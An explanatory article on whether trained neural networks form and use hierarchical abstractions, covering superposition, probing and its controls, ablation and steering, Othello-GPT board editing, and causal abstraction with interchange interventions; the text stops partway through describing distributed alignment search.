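# Hierarchical abstractions in trained neural networks and whether the networks use them

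## Neural networks, internal representations and levels of abstraction

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training tunes those settings until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence. The network makes many intermediate calculations between input and output. Researchers who inspect them often find numbers that track something more abstract than the raw input, such as the presence of a wheel rather than the brightness of a pixel, or the country a city belongs to rather than the spelling of its name. Some of these abstractions form hierarchies. For example, wheels are parts of cars, and Tokyo is in Japan, which is in Asia. Research on these hierarchies covers where they come from, what form they take inside a network, and whether the network's behaviour depends on them.

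Neural networks acquire their abstractions through training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on reverse-engineering networks, points out that developers design only the training process. In almost all cases, they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

### Layers, activations and training

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights (the settings adjusted in training) and adds up the results. It then applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the new list on. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations, and each entry in the list corresponds roughly to a neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

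Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The weights start out random. The network processes some examples, and a loss function reduces its errors to one number. The training program uses calculus to find, for every weight at once, which direction of small change would lower that number, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this many times with more examples. For a language model, the errors are usually errors in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The loss has no term for wheels, clauses or plans. If a trained network has activations that track such things, either tracking them helped to lower the loss or it was a by-product of something else that did.

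Most current language models are transformers, and transformers have one peculiarity that matters a lot here. Each layer adds its output to a running vector (a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space) instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. There is one at every position in the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update from layer $l$ to the next, leaving out some rescaling, as

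$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \mathrm{attn}(x^l) + \mathrm{ffn}\big(x^l + \mathrm{attn}(x^l)\big)$$

where the attention block moves information between positions and the feed-forward block works on each position separately. So the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Whatever layer 3 adds is still there at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it.

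The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single attention head (one of several units that run in parallel in an attention block) often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different parts of the network have plenty of room to use different parts of the stream. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a network that behaves identically. Anyone looking for meaning in the stream therefore has to look for directions, which need not line up with the coordinates.

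### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that some part of the activations tracks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as a function from texts to numbers, such as one that is 1 for a text about dogs and 0 for any other. Under this definition, a feature exists whether or not any network tracks it.

In the simplest case, a single neuron tracks a feature. For instance, some neurons in the image network InceptionV1 respond to curves. More often, a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Other features need a subspace, which consists of several directions. For example, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on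 a circle, which requires more than one direction.

The linear representation hypothesis says that networks normally represent features as directions. It treats the activation vector as a sum, $f = \sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its direction. The strong version covers all features, and the circular representation of weekdays counts against it. The weak version covers only some features. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object, with some justification, that this is barely a hypothesis, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of those features. They want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, which is a good rule for claims about hierarchy too.

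A layer with 1,000 neurons can represent far more than 1,000 features, through what researchers call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were rarely active, it represented additional ones at other angles. This causes interference, because each active feature then slightly resembles its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

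Suppose at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a network with enough neurons can keep the overlap between any two feature directions below $\epsilon/k$. The active features together then disturb the reading of any other feature by at most $\epsilon$. Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough, even when the readout has to be linear. Since $m$ appears only inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the network stores it.

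As a result, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues remark that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, so examining neurons one at a time won't reveal a hierarchy of concepts there.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a feature from a network's activations. If a linear probe succeeds, the activations encode the feature in a simple form. Results depend heavily on which feature the researcher tests. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned from records of the board game Othello. It encoded the board relative to the current player, so linear probes did poorly at telling black stones from white (62–75% accuracy) but reached 99% at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

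A sparse autoencoder removes the need to guess the features in advance. It is a second network that turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of mostly zero feature strengths $a$, then uses them to rebuild an approximation $\hat{x}$. It is trained to minimise $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, $a$ is typically 16 to 128 times longer than $x$. The reconstruction loses some information. In an experiment cited by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, and the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model with a tenth of its training compute.

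Researchers can read a network's activations with probes and sparse autoencoders, but they have to change the activations to find out what those activations do. In an ablation, they remove a neuron, an attention head or a direction, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and check what the network can no longer do. When features share neurons, ablating one neuron disturbs several features at once, so the damage can be hard to interpret.

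Steering adds a direction to a network's activations to push its behaviour a chosen way. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. Steering is less dependable than this case suggests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can shift between layers and between languages, and that they are rarely exactly perpendicular, so adjusting one feature also changes others.

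The interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, is the most precise of these tools. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate it with capital cities in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", but replaces one component's activations with those saved from the first run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carried information that the answer depends on.

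### What a level of abstraction is

People use the word "abstract" loosely, so it helps to have an exact version. Take a system with detailed states $X$ and a rule $f$ that sorts those states into groups, so that many different detailed states land in the same group. The groups form a coarser description, $Z = f(X)$. Any sorting rule gives some coarser description, and most of them are useless. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, single out those that predict themselves:

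$$I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, how much one thing reveals about another. The equation requires that knowing only the past groups be as good for predicting the future groups as knowing every detail. Their illustration is a computer that runs the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the state of the individual electrons.

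Addition also shows how a grouping can fail. If whole numbers are grouped into even and odd, the groups of two numbers determine the group of their sum, so knowing the exact numbers doesn't improve the prediction. Even plus even, for example, is always even. This makes parity a level of abstraction for addition. Grouping numbers into small (0 to 4) and large (5 and up) doesn't produce a level of abstraction, because two small numbers can have a small sum (1 + 1) or a large one (4 + 4), and one needs the exact numbers to know which.

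Putting every state into a single group makes prediction perfect, because there is nothing left to predict. Rosas and colleagues class this case as trivial, and a meaningful level has to keep some distinctions that matter.

In a network without loops, the order of the layers plays the role of time. A level of abstraction is then a way of grouping the activation states at one layer so that knowing the group is enough to predict the group at a later layer, or the output. Because researchers can change activations at will, they can also test whether this coarse description correctly predicts the effects of interventions, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) require in *Causal Abstraction*.

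This definition does not refer to depth, and depth is a poor guide to how abstract a representation is. In image classifiers, abstraction does increase with depth to some extent, since categories such as cat and dog become easier to read out linearly in later layers. Language models show a different pattern. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured how many independent dimensions the activations occupy at each layer of five language models. The number peaked in the middle of the network, where the activations first amounted to a full linguistic abstraction of the input and first transferred well to other tasks.

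*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) compares model activations with brain scans. Layer 17's activations best predicted the scans, and the model's prediction loss began to drop sharply at the same layer. The interpretation is that earlier layers build up abstract features and later ones pick the next token. That seems plausible because the last layer has to produce a particular word, although the switch was more gradual in the Pythia models.

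### Five kinds of hierarchy

The word "hierarchy" covers several different relations, and finding one of them in a network is weak evidence for the others.

- **Parts and wholes.** Edges make up a wheel, and a wheel with other parts makes up a car. A wheel is not a kind of car, so little that is true of the whole carries down to the part.
- **Categories.** Here things do carry down: whatever holds for all mammals holds for dolphins. The stock example, Tokyo, Japan and Asia, comes from Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. Strictly speaking Tokyo is a part of Japan and they label it that way, but the places nest like categories (anything in Japan is in Asia), and their data on organisms contain categories proper.
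- **Trees.** In "The dog that chased the cats is tired", one clause sits inside another, and the verb "is" has to agree with the distant "dog" and ignore the nearby "cats". A clause can contain a clause that contains a clause, so the same type of unit can recur at every level.
- **Steps.** To work out (3 + 4) × 2, one first gets 7 and then doubles it. The 7 is neither a part of 14 nor a kind of 14. It comes earlier in the calculation, and the final result depends on it.
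- **Time.** A game-playing program might hold on to the subgoal "fetch the key" through twenty separate moves. The subgoal stays fixed while the moves change, and it helps to select each of them. This is the kind that invites talk of agents inside the network, though a goal that persists is not yet an agent.

### Whether an abstraction emerges and whether the network uses it

Each item on that list raises the questions of whether training produces activations that track the abstraction and whether the network's behaviour depends on those activations. Lee and colleagues call these representation formation and representation use, and they observe that the literature often conflates them. Formation concerns the path from the input to the activations, and use concerns the path from the activations to the output. Use implies formation, because a network cannot use information it doesn't hold,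 but a network can form a representation without using it.

A network's activations result from its input, so they may preserve many kinds of facts about that input that no later layer uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, even though nothing in the pond uses that information.

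Sakata and colleagues may have observed something like this. They tested models only on facts the models already got right, such as which group an animal belongs to. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, they could read an organism's correct parent category from the activations about 80% of the time. When they pushed the activations from one parent category towards another, the model's preference switched in only 12% of cases. In Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from Meta, the figures were 90% and 65%.

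Qwen3 14B may still use the category, since it did answer the questions. Garg and colleagues showed that the direction that reads a feature well may differ from the one along which the network stores it, so the push may have gone the wrong way. The information is there, as the 80% figure shows, but the 12% figure doesn't settle whether the model uses it in some other form.

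## Information a network holds and information it uses

A network encodes a piece of information if someone can read it out of the activations. It causally uses the information only if the information's natural variation across inputs helps determine the output. A probe tests only for encoding. A network small enough to check by hand can encode something perfectly without using it.

### A network with idle neurons

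Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network that adds three single-digit numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. It has one hidden layer of three neurons, with these activations:

$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k$$

The output layer multiplies the three activations by 0, 1 and 0 and adds them, so the output is $h_2$. For the input 1, 2, 3, the activations are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

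A probe would show that $h_1$ perfectly encodes the sum of the first two numbers, $i + j$, and that another neuron perfectly encodes the third, $k$. This doesn't establish that the network computes its answer by adding $k$ to the value of $h_1$, but changing $h_1$ can test that. On the input 4, 5, 6, $h_1$ is 9. If the network used $h_1$ this way, running it on 1, 2, 3 with $h_1$ set to 9 would give 9 + 3 = 12. The answer stays at 6 because the output weight on $h_1$ is zero.

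Geiger and colleagues picked these weights by hand, and a trained network seldom has such an exact zero. But a trained transformer's residual stream can also hold information that no later layer uses.

### Probes and their controls

One of the best-known probing results comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), a study of the language model Google released in 2018. Parts of speech were easiest to read from BERT's earlier layers, and successively later layers were best for sentence structure, who did what to whom, and which phrases referred to the same thing. Older language software performed these steps in much the same order, so BERT seemed to have learned a hierarchy that engineers used to build by hand. However, the probes could show only where BERT encoded each kind of information.

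A probe's accuracy may overstate what a network encodes, because the probe is itself a trained model and may learn part of the task on its own. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the word "walk" with the label "verb". Such a probe can score well by memorising a list of words and their labels, without using any information about a word's role in the sentence.

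Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabelled the text accordingly and trained the same kind of probe on the result. Since the network has no reason to encode random labels, the probe can succeed only by learning them itself. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

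$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a probe labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also gets 92% on random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is only 5 points, so the 97% isn't very impressive. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on parts of speech than probes with a hidden layer, at similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

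Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The ideal model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label, which would be a poor way to model the real task. The objection seems right, and one answer is to design the control around the shortcut a probe is likely to take.

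*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations from a given point in a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in. Activations from early points succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a point was. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 main probes beat that control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

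Controls of this kind can't show whether a network uses the information it encodes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on tasks where a property such as verb tense made no difference to the right answer, and found that probes could still recover the property. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property by removing it. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could find the property. They then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property hurt BERT's performance.

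### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found "significant" activity in its brain because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that the remedy is to run each method on networks that have learned nothing.

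The proposed test is simple. Randomise the network's weights $B$ times, train a probe on each random version, and count how many of these probes do at least as well as the probe on the real network. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that match or beat the real one}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applies the test to a probe that reads from BERT whether a film review is positive or negative. The probe did better than guessing at every layer, but the test did not distinguish BERT from its randomised versions at any layer. A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives each word its own fixed vector, and the probe can learn which vectors tend to appear in negative reviews.

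For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed. For the locations of places, the paper kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and randomised everything after them. A linear probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Training had therefore put some geographic information into the layers, but much of it was already in the word vectors.

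Sparse autoencoders face a similar difficulty. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and they scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and the gap was narrower for the larger models. When they gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores dropped to near chance, which suggests that the random networks were passing along the structure of the text.

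Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random models that the standard scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models responded to only one token or a handful at every layer. This matters for hierarchy because responding to a wider range of tokens would make a feature abstract.

Causal methods can also fail this test, because researchers have found plausible circuits in random networks and plausible matches between random networks and algorithms.

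Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether training added information, but it can't show which information the network uses. For example, BERT might depend heavily on the tone of individual words, even though a random network would preserve that information just as well.

### Removing information and putting it in

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a network's behaviour. Steering and patching test whether changing some information is sufficient to change the behaviour in the predicted way.

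Ablation can miss a component that the network uses, because another component may perform the same computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal. Someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, and someone who removed everything except $A$ would conclude that $A$ explains the whole behaviour.

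Setting $A$ to chosen values is more informative. When $X$ is 0, setting $A$ to 1 changes the output to 1, so $A$ can affect the answer. When $X$ is 1, setting $A$ to 0 leaves the output at 1, so something other than $A$ must be able to produce the answer.

Language models can partly compensate for the loss of a component. McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, a later layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which might be expected to encourage backups because it switches off random parts of a network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of text. Each head directly adds some amount to the next token's score, so removing the head would lower the score by that amount if nothing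 compensated. For many heads in later layers, the score usually fell, but by less than that amount. A small effect from ablating a component is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing.

Ablation can also make a neuron seem more important than it is. If the neuron is never zero on real inputs, setting it to zero gives the later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage.

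Steering has the same weakness, because a large enough push can move the activations to values that no real input would produce. The output may change as predicted, but this is weak evidence that the network responds to the much smaller differences between real inputs. Patching is safer because the new values come from a real run of the network, though the combination of old and new values may never occur naturally. The best evidence comes from an edit that has the predicted effect, when that effect is so detailed that disruption alone would be unlikely to produce it.

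### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-studied case of this kind. Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Players must place each new disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on who owns each disc, and a disc's owner can change many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of squares, such as D3 or C5, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because another model trained without any of the games that open with C5, one of the four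 possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then probed for the state of the board. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty did little better than they did on an untrained network, where they were wrong about 27% of the time. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board. The control with an untrained network is evidence against this, because the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time there, so it couldn't work out the board from a scrambled record of the moves.

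*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of the remaining doubt by labeling pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes reached the 99% accuracy mentioned earlier. In hindsight this encoding makes sense, because the same rule then determines the legal moves for both players. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also found a representation of the board in seven language models that they trained on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

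A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that these directions have a common structure. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state (empty, mine or yours). It turns the activations into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination as

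$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

This reached the same 99% accuracy with just over half as many parameters. The model therefore encodes the board by square and by owner, rather than as 192 unrelated facts.

#### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the board encoded in the model's activations affects its predictions. They chose one disc in a position and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Half of their 2,000 test boards could not occur in a legal game. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a probe direction to the residual stream.

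| Study | Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Change a disc's colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Disruption alone is unlikely to explain these results. A random disturbance might make the model worse at Othello, but it wouldn't make the model predict almost exactly the moves that are legal on a different board. The results for unreachable boards are especially strong evidence, since the model can't have seen any game that led to them.

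There are still reasons for caution about how the edits work. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer and the next layer flipped it back. They had to repeat the edit at every later layer. Nanda and colleagues also needed to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still draw on what earlier layers wrote, or that the model may repair itself, as in the Hydra effect.

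The strength of the push also matters. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg changed several squares at once with almost no errors, but they tried ten strengths for each edit on every test position. This shows that some strength works, which is a weaker result than showing that one fixed strength works everywhere.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found that a probe's direction needn't be exact to steer a model's play. They trained one model on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 would mean identical, but directions from one game steered play in the other nearly as well as that game's own directions. The researchers intervened at all eight layers at once, which they note may be more than necessary. A successful edit is good evidence that the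 model uses the board, but weaker evidence that it stores the board along precisely the direction the probe found.

#### One board and many local rules

The edits show that changing the encoded board is enough to change the moves. It is less clear whether the model always needs the board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layers at which they could correctly read the complete board and the legal moves. From about move 30, they could often read the legal moves at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so the model may have a shortcut. Yet edits to the board still worked in this phase, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has more than one route to the answer, like the network with two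 copies of $X$.

Researchers also disagree about whether the model computes the board with a single compact algorithm or a large collection of local rules. The model can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would, because that would require about as many layers as there are moves in a game, and it has only eight.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that follows one such rule. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the model have to outweigh it.

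Singh and colleagues looked for more of these neurons by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the state of the board, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, but it did much worse when they removed those neurons.

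A more targeted ablation removed the neurons that respond to one particular line of discs that makes a given square legal. The comparison was between positions where that line made the move legal (the target positions) and positions where a different line did. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the target positions and 8% of the others. The neurons therefore do something close to what their trees describe. But in most of the target positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. More than half of the neurons in the layer also didn't fit a simple rule.

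The local rules are compatible with the model representing the board, since they can write to a shared board and read from it. The edits suggest that later layers do read from it. The rules do cast doubt on whether the model has a general rule for trapping discs, rather than many separate fragments that together cover most cases. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves stays low but grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

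Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello models rely on the board, without looking inside the networks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small number of examples, and checked how it labelled new games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. The Othello models tended instead to group games by which moves were legal next.

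Grouping boards by the moves they currently allow gives less detail than the full board. It also isn't a self-contained level of abstraction, because two boards can allow the same moves now and different moves a turn later. Predicting the rest of the game would therefore still require the board. But the currently legal moves are enough to predict the next move, which is what the network was trained to do.

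The training data also make a large difference. Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 112,000 championship games, far fewer than the 20 million random ones. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of the squares wrong. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and others found that a model trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and others replaced even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The model trained on random games did not have this problem.

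## Testing whether a network carries out a higher-level algorithm

The Othello edits tested whether a network uses one thing it encodes, the board. Showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm requires more evidence. An algorithm computes intermediate values in some order and combines them in a definite way, and a network could use the same values but combine them differently. To test for the whole algorithm, researchers use causal abstraction, in which they make matching changes to the algorithm and the network and check whether the two respond alike.

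### Matching swaps in an algorithm and a network

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers correctly. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, then adds the third. For the input [1, 3, 5], the intermediate sum would be 4 and the output 9. For [4, 5, 6], they would be 9 and 15. If the algorithm runs on [1, 3, 5] but its intermediate sum of 4 is replaced with the 9 from [4, 5, 6], the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

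The next step is to make the same swap inside the network, with an interchange intervention. Suppose a researcher suspects that hidden unit L3 holds the intermediate sum. The researcher runs the network on [1, 3, 5], but gives L3 the activation it has on [4, 5, 6]. If the network outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 plays the role of the intermediate sum.

An output of 14 is informative because neither input normally produces it. If L3 had no effect, the output would stay at 9. It would be 15 if L3 held the total of all three numbers, and 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 if L3 held only the first number. One swap could give the predicted output by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs.

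### Causal models, alignment maps and accuracy

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes the variables that depend on it. The addition algorithm is a causal model with a few variables, and a neural network is a causal model with a variable for every neuron.

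An alignment map connects the two. For each variable $X$ in the algorithm, it specifies a part of the network, $\Pi_X$, and a function $\tau_X$ that translates the activations there into values of $X$. In the example, $\Pi_X$ is L3, and $\tau_X$ translates L3's activation into a number such as 4 or 9.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, count an algorithm $A$ as an abstraction of a network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some part $I$ of the network to a value $i$,

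$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

The researcher intervenes on the network and translates the result into the terms of the algorithm. The researcher also translates the original input and the intervention into those terms, then runs the algorithm with both. For the network to carry out the algorithm, the two results must match.

In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment map combines three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging others into groups, and treating many activation patterns as the same value. These operations group detailed states, which is what defines a level of abstraction, but the groups must also respond correctly to interventions.

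Most possible activations have no obvious translation into the algorithm. If L3 takes only certain values on real inputs, it is unclear what any other value would mean. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only activations saved from real runs. Under the hypothesis, for example, an activation saved from [4, 5, 6] means 9.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. For a single variable $X$ and a set $D$ of input pairs, it is

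$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\tau\big(N_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(s)}(b)\big) = A_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)\Big]$$

where $b$ is the base input, $s$ is the source input that supplies the new value, and the bracket counts as 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and a much lower IIA, because it may solve the task in some other way.

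### Which swaps should flip the answer

The standard test case is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the right answer is the truth value of $(a=b)=(c=d)$, which is true if both pairs match or neither does. For example, the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but false for (A, B, C, C).

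The obvious algorithm is a small tree that checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. For the base input (A, A, A, B), the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is false. If a swap replaces only the left pair's result with the source's, the answer should change to true exactly when the source's left pair doesn't match.

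| Source input | Source's own answer | Expected answer if the swap carries "left pair matches" | Expected answer if it carries only the first object | Expected answer if it carries the source's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B, B, C, D) | False | False | True | False |
| (C, C, B, B) | True | False | True | True |
| (B, A, A, A) | False | True | True | False |
| (A, B, C, D) | True | True | False | True |

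These four swaps are enough to distinguish the three hypotheses. The third row is especially clear because the base and the source are each false, but combining the source's left pair with the base's right pair gives true.

Three possible objects give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 possible swaps for either pair alone and 531,441 for both pairs at once with separate sources. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four hidden neurons handle the left pair and four others handle the right pair. They confirmed by computer that it agrees with the tree algorithm in every case. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which neurons to swap, or whether to swap whole neurons.

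### Distributed alignment search

A correct hypothesis can fail the test if the researcher looks at individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues show this with a two-neuron network that computes "and", which is true only if both inputs are 1. The network rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the resulting activations, subtracts 1.8, and outputs true if the result is positive.

For the input (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and the result is −1.2, so the output is false. For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the result is 0.08, so the output is true. If the first neuron held the first input, copying its 0.60 from the second run into the first should make the output true, as if the input had been (1, 1). But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the output stays false.

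The network nevertheless keeps its two inputs separate, as hypothesized. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers the original values, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 1) and then restoring the rotation gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a suitable rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, $k$, for the variable. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
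2. Rotate both activation vectors with the same matrix $R$.
3. Replace $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
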